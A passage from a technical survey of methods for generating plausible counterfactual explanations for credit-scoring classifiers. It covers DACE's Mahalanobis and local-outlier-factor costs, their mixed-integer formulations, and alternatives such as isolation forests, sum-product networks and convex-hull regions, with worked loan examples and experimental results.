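The first fault lies in the change itself and the second in where the applicant ends up. DACE has a term for each:

cost(x, x′) = d(x, x′)² + λ · LOFₖ(x′)

The Mahalanobis distance d measures the change, allowing for correlation between features. The local outlier factor, LOFₖ, measures how isolated x′ is compared with its k nearest neighbours in the data. The modeller chooses λ, the weight of the second term.

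### A distance that allows for correlation

Write a for the change x′ − x. The Mahalanobis distance is then:

d(x, x′) = √(aᵀ Σ⁻¹ a)

Σ is the covariance matrix of the training data, which records how much each feature varies and how each pair of features varies together. For two features with a variance of 1 and a correlation of r, the formula becomes:

d² = (a₁² − 2r a₁a₂ + a₂²) / (1 − r²)

Suppose r = 0.9. Raising the first feature alone by one unit gives d² = 1/0.19, a distance of 2.29. Raising both by one unit gives d² = 0.2/0.19, a distance of 1.03. The second action changes more, but its distance is smaller because it follows the correlation in the data. Raising one feature and lowering the other by one unit each goes against the correlation and gives a distance of 4.47. If the features were uncorrelated, the first two distances would be 1 and 1.41, and their order would reverse.

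This property works against sparsity. Under the MAD cost, changing an extra feature always raises the cost, but the Mahalanobis distance can fall when a correlated feature changes too. In the thesis experiments, Kanamori capped the number of changed features at four to keep the explanations readable.

The distance depends only on the change, so a given change has the same distance for everyone, and a decrease counts as much as an equal increase. Kanamori acknowledges that the distance captures only linear relationships between features, not which feature causes which. If a degree raises income but a higher income does not produce a degree, the distance still treats the two symmetrically.

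The 0–1 columns that encode a categorical feature always add up to 1, so the covariance matrix of fully one-hot encoded data has no inverse. An implementation has to remove the redundant columns or use a substitute for the inverse.

### The local outlier factor

The second term comes from *LOF* (2000), by Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues. Some earlier detectors flagged a point as an outlier if most of the data lay further from it than a fixed distance. *LOF* describes a dataset with a loose cluster of 400 points, a tight cluster of 100, and a stray point just outside the tight cluster. The stray point can be nearer to the tight cluster than the loose cluster's points are to one another, in which case no fixed distance flags it without also flagging points in the loose cluster.

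LOF avoids this by comparing the density around a point with the density around its neighbours. For a point p and a chosen number of neighbours k, the calculation has four steps:

1. For every data point o, find the distance from o to its own k-th nearest neighbour, called the k-distance of o.
2. The reachability distance from p to o is the actual distance between them or the k-distance of o, whichever is larger.
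3. The local reachability density of p, written lrd(p), is 1 divided by the average reachability distance from p to its k nearest neighbours.
4. LOF(p) is the average density of those neighbours divided by lrd(p).

A point deep inside a cluster has an LOF close to 1 because its density matches that of its neighbours. A point in a much sparser spot than its neighbours has a higher LOF. The second step smooths out random variation among points very close to o, and a larger k smooths out more.

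In the loan example, suppose the lender's data contain three accepted applicants, with incomes and debts of (36, 14), (38, 14) and (50, 10). With k = 1 and distance measured as before, dividing income differences by 10 and debt differences by 5, the first two applicants lie 0.2 apart, so each has a density of 1/0.2 = 5. The third lies 2.0 from its nearest neighbour and has a density of 0.5.

The refused applicant has an income of 35 and debts of 20. Raising income to 41 puts them at a distance of 1.5 from the nearest accepted applicant, (38, 14), so the 1-LOF is 5 × 1.5 = 7.5. Reducing debt to 15 puts them at a distance of 0.3 from (36, 14), so the 1-LOF is 5 × 0.3 = 1.5. The table adds these scores to the original costs, which replace the Mahalanobis term to keep the arithmetic simple.

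| Income | Debt | Original cost | 1-LOF | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 20 | 0.6 | 7.5 | 0.6 + 7.5λ |
| 35 | 15 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 + 1.5λ |
| 41 | 15 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 1.6 + 2.5λ |

The first two totals are equal when λ = 0.4/6, or about 0.067. Below that value, the optimal counterfactual is an income of 41, as it was without the LOF term, and above it, a debt of 15. Changing both features is not optimal for any λ.

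The LOF term also invalidates the shortcut of listing only one value between each pair of neighbouring thresholds in a tree ensemble. That shortcut requires a cost that is a sum over features, and neither of DACE's terms is one. For example, changing income to 36 and debt to 15 has an original cost of 1.1 and a 1-LOF of 1.0, so it has a lower total cost than changing only the debt to 15 once λ exceeds 0.2. The shortened list omits this counterfactual because no tree has a threshold at 36.

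### Why the direct formulation failed

A mixed-integer linear programme needs a linear cost, but both of DACE's terms involve products. Expanding the squared distance gives a product for every pair of menu variables. A standard trick replaces each product of two binary variables π and π′ with a new variable z and three constraints: z ≤ π, z ≤ π′ and z ≥ π + π′ − 1. The number of new variables therefore grows with the square of the number of menu entries. Kanamori gave real-valued features about 100 entries each. With 100 entries for each of the 23 features in the FICO data, there would be about 2.5 million pairs.

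The LOF term has the same problem with data points. Rearranging its definition gives:

LOFₖ(x′) = (average density of the neighbours) × (average reachability distance from x′ to them)

The modeller can calculate each data point's density in advance, but which points count as neighbours depends on x′, so the solver's choices affect both averages. Multiplying these averages pairs every possible neighbour with every other, which takes on the order of N² new variables for N data points. In preliminary tests, the solver often failed to find a good solution to this direct formulation within 600 seconds.

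Kanamori and colleagues therefore fixed k at 1 in the cost, so each average has one term and both terms refer to the same data point. The product is then a constant density multiplied by one reachability distance.

They also replaced the squared Mahalanobis distance. The inverse covariance matrix can always be split into a product Σ⁻¹ = UᵀU, which means that d² is the sum of the squared entries of the vector Ua. DACE adds up the absolute values of those entries instead, giving what Kanamori calls the ℓ1-norm based Mahalanobis distance. Each entry j needs one variable δⱼ and two constraints:

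−δⱼ ≤ (Ua)ⱼ ≤ δⱼ

The solver minimises the sum of the δⱼ, so each one equals the absolute value. The distance term needs one extra variable per feature, whereas the direct version needed millions.

### Finding the nearest neighbour with linear constraints

The solver still has to work out which data point is nearest to a counterfactual that it has not yet chosen. For each data point n, let Δₙ be its distance from the counterfactual. Δₙ is linear in the menu variables because the distance adds up feature by feature and the modeller can calculate each menu entry's contribution in advance. Let νₙ be a binary variable that equals 1 if n is the nearest point, and ρₙ a continuous variable for the reachability distance. The constraints are:

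Σₙ νₙ = 1
Δₙ − Δₘ ≤ Cₙ(1 − νₙ) for every pair n, m
ρₙ ≥ rₙνₙ for every n
ρₙ ≥ Δₙ − Cₙ(1 − νₙ) for every n

Here rₙ is the distance from n to its own nearest neighbour, and Cₙ is a constant at least as large as Δₙ can ever be. If νₙ = 1, the second line forces n to be at least as close as every other data point, and the last two lines force ρₙ to be at least the reachability distance. If νₙ = 0, the big-M constant Cₙ switches these constraints off and ρₙ can be 0. The full objective is:

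minimise Σⱼ δⱼ + λ Σₙ lrd(n) ρₙ

The second line is needed even though the solver minimises the cost. In the loan example, without this line the solver could match an income of 41 with the third accepted applicant, (50, 10), which is 2.9 away but has a density of only 0.5. The LOF would then be 0.5 × 2.9 = 1.45 instead of 7.5.

These comparisons are also the largest part of the programme, because DACE needs on the order of N variables for the neighbours but N² constraints to compare them. Twenty data points require 400 comparisons, and 7,500 require about 56 million. Nguyen Thanh, Giang Thi Thu and colleagues (2025), in *Constraint-Reduced MILP with Local Outlier Factor Modeling for Plausible Counterfactual Explanations*, used 20 points for consistency with the original experiments. DACE's objective therefore contains the LOF of the counterfactual relative to a small sample of the data.

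The big-M constants also loosen the relaxation. For the income of 41, even with the smallest constants that the four candidates in the example allow, the relaxation can set ν to 0.4 for the second accepted applicant and 0.6 for the third. The LOF term then falls from 7.5 to 3.75. The solver has to branch on the neighbours to raise this bound, in addition to any branching the classifier requires.

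### What the solver's proof covers

When the solver closes the optimality gap, it proves that no counterfactual in the menu has a lower value of the substitute cost. Kanamori gives one guarantee that links this to the original cost. Let â minimise the L1 version of the distance and let a* minimise the true Mahalanobis distance over the same set of actions. With D features:

‖Uâ‖₂ ≤ ‖Uâ‖₁ ≤ ‖Ua*‖₁ ≤ √D ‖Ua*‖₂

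The first and last steps hold for any vector, and the middle one holds because â minimises the L1 version. The true distance of â is therefore at most √D times the smallest possible. This factor is 4.8 for the 23 features of the FICO data and 7.8 for the 61 columns of the one-hot encoded German Credit data. DACE's original cost uses the squared distance, for which the factors are 23 and 61.

This guarantee is weak and covers only the distance term. Once the LOF term enters the objective, the solver no longer minimises ‖Ua‖₁ alone, so the middle step of the proof fails. The proof also does not bound the difference between LOF computed with one neighbour and LOF computed with ten. Squaring the distance changes the balance between the two terms for a given λ, because doubling an action doubles the L1 distance but quadruples the squared distance.

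The L1 distance also depends on a choice that has no effect on the true distance. Many matrices U satisfy UᵀU = Σ⁻¹. The sum of the squared entries of Ua is the same for all of them, but the sum of the absolute values is not. Nguyen Thanh and colleagues use the Cholesky factor, a triangular matrix that depends on the order of the features. With the earlier correlation of 0.9, the distances are:

| Action | True distance | Cholesky factor | Cholesky, features swapped | Symmetric square root |
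|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2.29 | 2.29 | 3.06 | 3.16 |
| (0, 1) | 2.29 | 3.06 | 2.29 | 3.16 |
| (1, 1) | 1.03 | 1.23 | 1.23 | 1.45 |

Suppose an applicant can reverse a decision by raising either the first feature by 1 or the second by 0.9. The true distances are 2.29 and 2.06, so the second action is better. With the Cholesky factor, the L1 distances are 2.29 and 2.76, so the solver returns the first action and proves it optimal. If the modeller lists the features in the other order, the solver returns the second action and proves that one optimal. Parmentier and Vidal argued that an optimal counterfactual depends only on its mathematical definition. This is true of DACE only if the definition includes the matrix U.

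In a bachelor's thesis, *Advancing cost function design in Distribution Aware Counterfactual Explanation*, De Vries (2023) kept the squares but approximated each one with 40 straight lines, which avoids the products that made the squared distance so slow to optimise. Because a square curves upwards and the solver is minimising, the highest of the lines gives the approximate value without any new binary variables. This also removes almost all of the dependence on U. For 100 FICO applicants and a logistic regression classifier, the average Mahalanobis distance fell from 3.59 to 3.09, and the average time went from 40 to 39 seconds. On the German data, the distance fell only from 1.97 to 1.91, and the time rose from 3 to 4 seconds.

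Fixing k at 1 is harder to repair. In the loan example, points with incomes of 47 and 49 and debts still at 20 are both 2.1 from the nearest accepted applicant. But the first has a 1-LOF of 10.5 and the second 1.05, because the nearest applicant changes from (38, 14) to the isolated (50, 10). With k = 1, a single unusual person can make the area around them look normal. Larger neighbourhoods reduce this effect, and the open-source machine learning toolkit Weka uses 10 to 40 neighbours by default.

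To use 5 and 10 neighbours, De Vries replaced LOF with a simpler ratio that is easier to make linear. On the German data, the average 10-LOF of the counterfactuals rose slightly, from 1.21 to 1.24 with 5 neighbours and 1.23 with 10, while their distance fell. The new score may have carried less weight at the same λ, so this is weak evidence that one neighbour is enough.

The best argument for the substitute cost is that it worked better in practice. Kanamori reports that its solutions had a lower original cost than those the direct formulation produced in preliminary tests. A proven optimum for an approximate cost can be better than the solution from an unfinished search on the exact cost. Users can also quickly calculate the original cost of a returned counterfactual, so they can at least compare it with other candidates.

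### What the experiments compared

Kanamori and colleagues tested DACE on the FICO and German Credit data, with logistic regression and random forests of 100 trees as classifiers. They solved every problem using CPLEX, a commercial solver, with a 600-second limit. They measured the Mahalanobis distance of each action, the 10-LOF of each counterfactual and the solving time.

The three baselines were the percentile cost, the MAD cost and a cost based on correlation coefficients, taken from work on adversarial examples (tiny changes designed to fool a classifier). Kanamori and colleagues solved all three as mixed-integer programmes too. The same solver minimised every cost, so the experiment compares the cost functions and gives no evidence about exact versus heuristic search.

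The thesis repeated the comparison, limiting counterfactuals to four changed features and adding two datasets and a small neural network. These are its averages for the original datasets and classifiers, with the distance first and the 10-LOF second:

| Data and classifier | Percentile cost | MAD cost | Correlation cost | DACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICO, logistic regression | 5.44 / 1.49 | 8.49 / 1.49 | 9.34 / 1.50 | 2.50 / 1.32 |
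| FICO, random forest | 2.12 / 1.33 | 2.11 / 1.39 | 2.45 / 1.29 | 1.90 / 1.24 |
| German, logistic regression | 6.61 / 1.23 | 9.51 / 1.24 | 6.52 / 1.23 | 3.76 / 1.18 |
| German, random forest | 8.25 / 1.23 | 9.02 / 1.48 | 8.07 / 1.53 | 3.91 / 1.09 |

DACE had the lowest average on both measures in every setting, including the neural networks and the extra datasets. The differences in distance were often large, but those in 10-LOF were mostly small compared with the variation between applicants. For logistic regression on FICO, the standard deviation of 10-LOF was 0.43 for DACE and about 1 for the baselines.

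DACE should score best on this test because the two measures are close to the two terms it minimises, while the baselines minimise other things. A comparison of percentile shifts would likewise favour the percentile cost. The results show that the substitute cost approximates the original measures well enough to lower them. They don't show whether a lower LOF means a more realistic applicant, and Kanamori leaves studies with real users to future work.

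De Vries reran the comparison on 100 applicants from the FICO data and 228 from the German data, allowing at most three features to change, and found that DACE's advantage was less consistent. DACE had the lowest average distance in two of the four settings and the lowest 10-LOF in three. For random forests on the German data, the percentile cost gave a distance of 1.45 against 1.82 for DACE, though DACE had the lower 10-LOF.

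DACE is much slower than the baselines. In Kanamori's thesis experiments on FICO, it averaged 41 seconds per applicant for logistic regression, while the baselines took 0.05 to 0.06 seconds. For random forests it averaged 207 seconds against 16 to 26. It was slowest for random forests on a wine-quality dataset, averaging 492 seconds against 7 to 11. That average is close to the 600-second limit, which suggests that the solver ran out of time for many instances. In those cases it returned the best solution it had found so far, without proof that this solution minimised even the substitute cost.

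The solving times for neural networks on FICO are a similar warning sign. They averaged 305 seconds with a standard deviation of 260. With a cap of 600 seconds, a spread that wide means many searches probably finished quickly and many others stopped at the limit.

The LOF term takes up most of the search time. When de Vries removed it by setting λ to zero for logistic regression on FICO, the average time fell from 40 seconds to 1.9, the 10-LOF rose from 1.29 to 1.41, and the distance fell from 3.59 to 3.33. Including the term thus made the search about 20 times slower and improved the 10-LOF only modestly. In their later work on the order of changes, Kanamori and colleagues used DACE's L1 distance as one of their costs and left out the LOF term.

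The right value of λ also varies by dataset. Kanamori tried values from 0.001 to 100 and found, as expected, that lowering the LOF increased the distance. The thesis then used λ = 1 for FICO and 0.01 for German Credit. Kanamori suggests showing applicants several counterfactuals made with different values of λ, which requires solving the slow optimisation problem once for each value.

### Removing most of the constraints

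Nguyen Thanh and colleagues found a way to identify the nearest neighbour without comparing every pair of data points. They add one continuous variable, t, for the distance to the nearest point, and replace the N² comparisons with 2N constraints:

Δₙ − M(1 − νₙ) ≤ t ≤ Δₙ for every n

The right-hand side keeps t at or below every distance. If νₙ = 1, the left-hand side forces t to be at least Δₙ, so both sides can hold only if Δₙ is the smallest distance. In the loan example, a debt of 15 lies 0.3, 0.5 and 2.5 from the three accepted applicants, so t can be at most 0.3. Setting ν = 1 for the second applicant would require t to be at least 0.5, and for the third at least 2.5, so the solver must choose the first.

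The new constraints are equivalent to the N² comparisons with M in place of Cₙ, because a suitable t exists exactly when every left-hand side is at most every right-hand side. The relaxation is therefore no tighter than before. It can be slightly looser, because Nguyen Thanh and colleagues use a single M at least as large as the largest Cₙ. Using Cₙ in each constraint would give the same relaxation as the original. Any gain in speed must come from the smaller programme, mainly because each relaxation takes less time to solve.

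To measure the effect, they generated counterfactuals for ten rejected applicants for each combination of dataset and classifier. The datasets were German Credit and the FICO home equity data, and N was 20, which cuts 400 comparisons to 40 constraints. They also added a third classifier, a linear support vector machine, which is another kind of linear classifier. The average times in seconds were:

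| Data | Classifier | Original DACE | Reduced version | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | Logistic regression | 2.61 | 1.32 | 49% |
| German | Random forest | 59.73 | 35.75 | 40% |
| German | Support vector machine | 2.42 | 1.27 | 48% |
| FICO | Logistic regression | 28.49 | 16.64 | 42% |
| FICO | Random forest | 1,114.90 | 242.76 | 78% |
| FICO | Support vector machine | 73.91 | 18.27 | 75% |

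Nguyen Thanh and colleagues describe the saving as at least 50%, but only two of the six settings reach that figure. Ten applicants is also a small sample when solving times vary so much. For random forests on the German data, the reduced version took 36 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 32. The reduced version was faster in all six settings, though, and the saving was greatest on the two slowest problems. The quality of the counterfactuals did not change, as expected when two programmes have the same optimum.

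They also raised N to 50, 100 and 200 for the two linear classifiers, and the reduced version remained faster. This matters more than the saving at N = 20, because a larger sample better represents where real applicants lie. With 7,500 data points, 15,000 constraints would replace the 56 million comparisons. The programme would still need 7,500 binary variables to mark the nearest neighbour, plus the variables that encode the classifier, and it would still use an L1 distance and a single neighbour.

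A modeller can avoid choosing λ by limiting LOF instead of penalising it. *ACE* rejects any candidate with an LOF above a threshold, typically 1.5. DACE's variables allow the same rule in a mixed-integer programme, through the constraint Σₙ lrd(n) ρₙ ≤ τ, where τ is the limit. In the loan example, a limit of 2 rules out an income of 41, and a debt of 15 becomes optimal at a cost of 1.0. The modeller still has to choose τ, and a limit that is too strict can leave some applicants with no counterfactual. Other exact methods limit different scores. Němeček and colleagues constrain likelihood, and *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (2026) limits an isolation-forest score.

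## Other ways to write plausibility as linear constraints

DACE needs a binary variable for every data point because LOF compares the counterfactual with its neighbours. A modeller can avoid this by summarising the data before the solver starts, either with a fitted model or with a region drawn around a few real cases, so that the programme contains only the summary. An isolation forest is the most convenient summary for a tree ensemble because it also consists of trees.

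### Isolation forests

An isolation forest detects outliers with random trees. Each tree repeatedly splits a random subset of the data, choosing the feature and the threshold at random, until every point is alone in a leaf. An unusual point tends to be alone after a few splits, so a low average depth across the trees marks an outlier.

Parmentier and Vidal train an isolation forest on the training examples of the desired class and encode it with the same kind of flow variables s(v) as the classifier's trees. One further constraint limits the outlier score:

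Σₜ Σᵥ depth(v) · s(v) ≥ δ × (number of isolation trees)

The inner sum runs over the leaves of tree t. Each leaf's depth is a constant, so the constraint is linear. Only one leaf per tree has a flow of 1, so the left-hand side is exactly the total depth of the leaves the counterfactual reaches. As long as the intervals between thresholds use the thresholds of both forests, the solver needs only one candidate value in each interval. DACE's cost function ruled out this shortcut.

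In the loan example, the accepted applicants have incomes and debts of (36, 14), (38, 14) and (50, 10). Suppose one isolation tree splits on income at 44 and then at 37, and another splits on debt at 12 and then on income at 37. The applicant at (50, 10) is alone in a leaf at depth 1 in both trees, and the other two are at depth 2. With δ = 1.5, the total depth across the two trees must be at least 3, so the solver cannot return a counterfactual that falls in the same leaf as (50, 10) in both trees.

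An income of 41 with a debt of 20 lands at depth 2 in both trees, so it passes the test. The solver returns it at a cost of 0.6, even though its 1-LOF was 7.5. Random thresholds always lie between the lowest and highest values in the data, so every isolation tree treats a debt of 20 like a debt of 14, the highest debt present, and adding trees would not help. In larger datasets the most extreme cases usually have a low depth, which discourages counterfactuals near them, but the forest still treats a value far beyond the data like one at its edge. Upper and lower limits on each feature would close this gap with little extra computation.

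Parmentier and Vidal set δ so that the isolation forest labels 10% of the training data as outliers. They then ran OCEAN without the plausibility constraint and checked how many of its counterfactuals still passed as inliers. The share was 0% on a dataset of credit card defaults, 25% on German Credit, 55% on Adult and 100% on two of the eight datasets. They attribute the failures to random forests assigning classes almost arbitrarily where data are scarce, so that a solver looking for the closest counterfactual finds the nearest sparse region that happens to have the desired class.

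The constraint guarantees that every counterfactual passes, but it roughly doubles the solving time. The average cost rose from 0.21 to 0.40 on Adult and from 0.09 to 1.13 on German Credit. Parmentier and Vidal argue that this is not a trade-off, because a misleading target does not help anyone reach a goal. Their argument depends on the score being accurate, and the debt of 20 shows that the score can be wrong.

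### Gaussian mixtures and other densities

Another approach estimates how likely each input is and requires the counterfactual to be likely enough. Artelt and Hammer (2020), in *Convex Density Constraints for Computing Plausible Counterfactual Explanations*, do this with a Gaussian mixture, which describes the data as m overlapping bell-shaped clusters:

p(x) = Σⱼ πⱼ N(x | μⱼ, Σⱼ)

Here πⱼ is the share of the data in cluster j, μⱼ its centre and Σⱼ its covariance matrix. The points with p(x) ≥ δ may form several disconnected regions, which makes the constraint hard to optimise over. Artelt and Hammer therefore replace the sum with its largest term. Because all m terms are positive, the largest is at most the full density and at least 1/m of it.

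Requiring cluster j alone to reach δ gives, after taking logarithms:

(x′ − μⱼ)ᵀ Σⱼ⁻¹ (x′ − μⱼ) + cⱼ ≤ −2 log δ

The constant cⱼ depends only on the cluster. The first term is the squared Mahalanobis distance from the cluster's centre, so x′ must lie inside an ellipse around that centre. Artelt and Hammer solve one problem per cluster and keep the closest counterfactual.

They also prove that a density constraint can make the validity constraint redundant, which bears on every strict plausibility constraint. Take the point closest to the factual that is dense enough in the desired class. If the classifier assigns this point to the desired class, it is the optimal counterfactual, so all classifiers that do this have the same counterfactual. On the Iris dataset of flower measurements, the median distance to the counterfactual was 1.80 for a linear classifier and 1.19 for a decision tree without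 the density constraint, and 4.06 for both with it.

Artelt and Hammer present this as a way to simplify the computation. It is also a reason for caution, because a counterfactual that is the same for every accurate classifier describes the accepted applicants and gives little information about the model that rejected this applicant.

The ellipse constraint is quadratic, so it cannot be used in a linear programme. Němeček and colleagues also point out that Gaussian mixtures cannot describe categorical features. Other density models suit a linear programme even less. A normalising flow, which transforms a simple distribution into a complicated one, also handles only continuous features and relies on smooth functions such as the exponential. Autoencoders, which compress an input and reconstruct it, would add a second neural network to the programme, and the kind that estimates likelihood gives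 only a lower bound on it. A kernel density estimate sums a non-linear function over all the training points.

### Sum-product networks in log space

Němeček and colleagues chose a sum-product network (SPN) for their method, LiCE (likely counterfactual explanations), because its calculations are almost linear after taking logarithms. An SPN has three kinds of node:

- A leaf holds the distribution of one feature.
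- A product node multiplies the values of children that cover different features, which treats those features as independent.
- A sum node takes a weighted average of children that cover the same features, with weights that add up to 1. It therefore represents a mixture of groups.

Suppose an SPN divides the accepted applicants into two groups with weights 0.6 and 0.4. For some counterfactual, the first group's leaves have natural-log values of −1.2 for income and −0.8 for debt, and the second group's have −1.8 and −1.2. In log space, each product node adds its leaves' values, which is exactly linear and gives −2 and −3. The sum node's value is log(0.6e⁻² + 0.4e⁻³) = −2.29, which is not a linear function of the product nodes' values.

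Němeček and colleagues replace the logarithm of the sum with a maximum, the same step that Artelt and Hammer took for Gaussian mixtures. For each child a with log-value oₐ and weight wₐ, let zₐ = oₐ + log wₐ. With n children:

max zₐ ≤ log Σₐ exp(zₐ) ≤ log(n · exp(max zₐ)) = max zₐ + log n

The first inequality holds because the sum contains its largest term and the other terms are positive. The second holds because none of the n terms exceeds the largest. The maximum is therefore never above the true value and never more than log n below it.

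In the example, the two values of z are −2 + log 0.6 = −2.51 and −3 + log 0.4 = −3.92. The approximation is −2.51, which is 0.22 below the true value of −2.29 and within the bound of log 2 = 0.69. The error reaches the bound only when all the weighted children are equal, and it almost disappears when one is much larger than the others.

This bound covers a single sum node with exact inputs, but errors build up in a deeper network. A product node adds up the errors of its children, and a sum node can add log n to the largest error among its children. For example, if the root is a sum node with two children, each the product of two sum nodes with three children, the error at the root can reach log 2 + 2 log 3 ≈ 2.89.

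The maximum needs a binary variable mₐ for each child:

oₙ ≤ oₐ + log wₐ + T mₐ for every child a
Σₐ mₐ = n − 1

T is a big-M constant, which Němeček and colleagues set to 100. Exactly one mₐ is 0, and the sum node's value oₙ cannot exceed the weighted value of that child. The solver chooses this child, and choosing any but the one with the largest weighted value has no advantage.

The leaves hold one feature each. For a categorical feature, the leaf's log-value is the sum of each category's log-probability multiplied by its one-hot variable, so it needs no new binary variables. For a numerical feature, scaled to run from 0 to 1, the leaf is a histogram with B bins. Bin i runs from tᵢ to tᵢ₊₁ and has likelihood qᵢ. The binary variable b̄ᵢ equals 1 if the value x′ lies outside bin i:

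b̄ᵢ ≥ tᵢ − x′
b̄ᵢ ≥ x′ + ε − tᵢ₊₁
Σᵢ b̄ᵢ = B − 1
o = Σᵢ (1 − b̄ᵢ) log qᵢ

The first line forces b̄ᵢ to 1 if x′ lies below the bin, and the second does so if x′ lies above it, where ε is a very small constant. Suppose incomes run from 0 to 100 and the bins meet at 30 and 50. Scaled to between 0 and 1, an income of 41 becomes 0.41 and the boundaries become 0.3 and 0.5. Then b̄₁ must be at least 0.11 and b̄₃ at least 0.09. Both are binary, so they equal 1, and the third line sets b̄₂ to 0.

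The relaxation of these constraints is loose. Without the whole-number requirement, b̄₁ can stay at 0.11, so the leaf can take 89% of its log-value from the first bin even though the income is outside that bin. If the first bin is the most likely, the relaxation overstates the counterfactual's plausibility, and the solver has to branch to correct this.

### How much the approximation matters

Němeček and colleagues compared the programme's log-likelihoods with the SPN's true values. The average error was 0.09 on Give Me Some Credit, 0.23 on German Credit and 0.53 on Adult. An error of 0.53 means that the true likelihood is 1.7 times the programme's figure, which is easier to interpret than their description of it as 2.92% of the log-likelihood. This error is small compared with the effect of a strict likelihood constraint, which raised the average log-likelihood on Adult by about 5.

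Because the approximation is a lower bound, the programme can reject a counterfactual that meets the likelihood threshold. If the threshold in the example were −2.4, the counterfactual's true value of −2.29 would meet it, but the programme would reject the counterfactual because its approximate value is −2.51. Every counterfactual the programme returns meets the threshold under the full SPN.

As a result, the solver's proof of optimality does not rule out a closer counterfactual that the programme wrongly rejected, and its proof of infeasibility does not show that every counterfactual is too unlikely under the SPN. Němeček and colleagues mention that adding log n to a sum node's value gives an upper bound instead, which is −1.82 in the example. A modeller could solve both versions. The lowest cost under the true SPN lies between the two optimal costs, and if the looser version is infeasible,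 no sufficiently likely counterfactual exists.

### Threshold or cost

LiCE can either require the log-likelihood at the root to reach a threshold or subtract α times that value from the objective it minimises. Němeček and colleagues tested α = 0.1 and thresholds at the lower quartile and the median of the training data's log-likelihoods. The table gives the average log-likelihood under the true SPN, where higher is more likely, followed by the average distance.

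| Version | Give Me Some Credit | Adult | German Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No likelihood in the programme | −27.9 / 5.9 | −17.8 / 5.8 | −43.6 / 4.4 |
| Added to the cost | −25.6 / 5.9 | −18.1 / 5.6 | −28.8 / 4.4 |
| Threshold at the lower quartile | −27.0 / 5.8 | −18.4 / 5.7 | −39.1 / 4.3 |
| Threshold at the median | −18.3 / 11.0 | −12.9 / 9.7 | −29.9 / 4.4 |

In every version, the solver returned up to ten solutions and Němeček and colleagues kept the most likely one. This partly explains why the first row does so well. The last row also averages over fewer people, since the solver often ran out of time on Give Me Some Credit.

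With α = 0.1, a counterfactual has to gain ten units of log-likelihood to justify one extra unit of distance. On the first two datasets, this weight had little effect, while the median threshold had a large effect but nearly doubled the distance. On German Credit, adding likelihood to the objective gave the most likely counterfactuals at no extra distance.

A threshold is easier to explain than a weight, because readers can understand "at least as likely as the median applicant" without knowing the units of the cost function. But the median is a strict threshold. Half of the training examples fail it by definition, whereas only a tenth fail Parmentier and Vidal's isolation-forest test. Němeček and colleagues also tried a milder rule for unusual people, which let the counterfactual be as unlikely as the factual. This rule raised the share of people with a counterfactual by at most ten percentage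 points.

*A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) combines the two ideas. It uses a normalising flow and penalises a counterfactual only by the amount its log-likelihood falls below the median. LiCE could do the same with one continuous variable h, the constraints h ≥ τ − o and h ≥ 0, and a penalty of αh in the objective, where o is the root's value and τ the threshold. The programme would then stay feasible for people who cannot reach the threshold.

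### Regions spanned by accepted cases

A modeller can also do without a score and require the counterfactual to lie among real accepted cases. Maragno and colleagues used the convex hull of the training examples in the desired class, which is the smallest region that contains them all and has no gaps or dents. Any point in it is a weighted average of those examples:

x′ = Σₗ λₗ xₗ, with Σₗ λₗ = 1 and λₗ ≥ 0

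These constraints are linear and need no binary variables. Because the hull can be too restrictive, Maragno and colleagues also allow x′ to lie within a distance ε of it.

*Provably Robust and Plausible Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks via Robust Optimisation* (Jiang, Lan and colleagues, 2023) defines a smaller region for each person. Its method, PROPLACE, is meant for lenders that retrain their models, because an explanation fails if an applicant makes the suggested change and is still refused by the new model. PROPLACE therefore looks for a counterfactual that the network would still accept if every parameter shifted by up to a fixed amount.

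Jiang and colleagues take the training examples that every such shifted network accepts and find the k closest to the factual. The plausible region is the convex hull of these neighbours and the factual. The hull includes the factual because the neighbours tend to lie far past the decision boundary, so a hull of the neighbours alone would contain only distant counterfactuals.

The search then alternates between two programmes. The first finds the closest counterfactual that lies in the region and is valid for every network on a list. The list starts with only the original network. The second finds the shifted network that gives this counterfactual the lowest score. If that score leads to refusal, the shifted network is added to the list and the first programme runs again. Jiang and colleagues prove that the process stops, and that it finds a counterfactual whenever at least one training example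 is robust.

In the loan example, ignoring the shifted networks, the two closest accepted applicants are (36, 14) and (38, 14). With the factual (35, 20), they form a triangle that contains no income above 38, so debt has to fall to 15. The point (35, 15) lies just outside the triangle, so the closest valid whole-number point inside it is (36, 15), at a distance of 1.1.

Němeček and colleagues object that the neighbours may themselves be outliers. If the factual lies in a sparse part of the data, its closest accepted cases may be just as unusual, and the region between them would then be improbable too. A hull can also cover empty space between groups of applicants. *CF-OPT* (2024), which studies counterfactuals for models that solve an optimisation problem as their last step, requires a plausible region to have a small volume so that it excludes improbable areas.

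The region can also conflict with rules about what an applicant can change. Suppose the applicant is 60, age cannot fall, and all the neighbours are younger. Any weight on a neighbour lowers the average age, so the only point left is the factual, which the lender refuses. The proof that a counterfactual exists no longer applies once the programme includes such a rule. Categories cause a similar problem. If the applicant rents and the counterfactual has to own a home, all the weight must go to neighbours who own one, so none can go to the factual to bring the counterfactual closer to it.

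In experiments with 50 people from each of four datasets, PROPLACE's counterfactuals had an average 10-LOF between 1.04 and 1.24. An earlier method by some of the same researchers also uses mixed-integer programmes and enforces the same robustness, but it has no plausible region, and its averages were between 1.69 and 2.48. This comparison is fairer than most because the methods differ mainly in the plausible region, and Jiang and colleagues did not optimise LOF directly. On two of the datasets, adding the region did not increase the distance.

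### A hard limit on LOF

*Manifold-Aligned Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks* (Tsiourvas, Sun and Perakis, 2024) also uses LOF, but as a constraint instead of a term in the objective. Its programme finds the nearest neighbour in much the same way as DACE. The paper also gives a version for k neighbours, which needs n(k + 1) binary variables for n data points.

The version for k neighbours contains an error. The correct limit involves 1 divided by the sum of the neighbours' densities, but the printed derivation uses the sum of 1 divided by each density. The two are equal only when k = 1. If all k neighbours have the same density, the printed constraint allows an LOF of up to k² times the intended limit, so with ten neighbours and a limit of 1, the LOF could reach 100. The experiments used k = 1, so the error does not affect them.

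Tsiourvas and colleagues also shrink the search. A ReLU network divides its inputs into regions in which each unit is either always on or always off, so the network is linear within each region. A region is "live" if it contains at least one real example of the desired class, and they search only the five live regions whose examples lie closest to the factual. Fixing the region removes all the binary variables that encode the network. It also makes the method a heuristic, because a closer counterfactual may lie in a region it skips.

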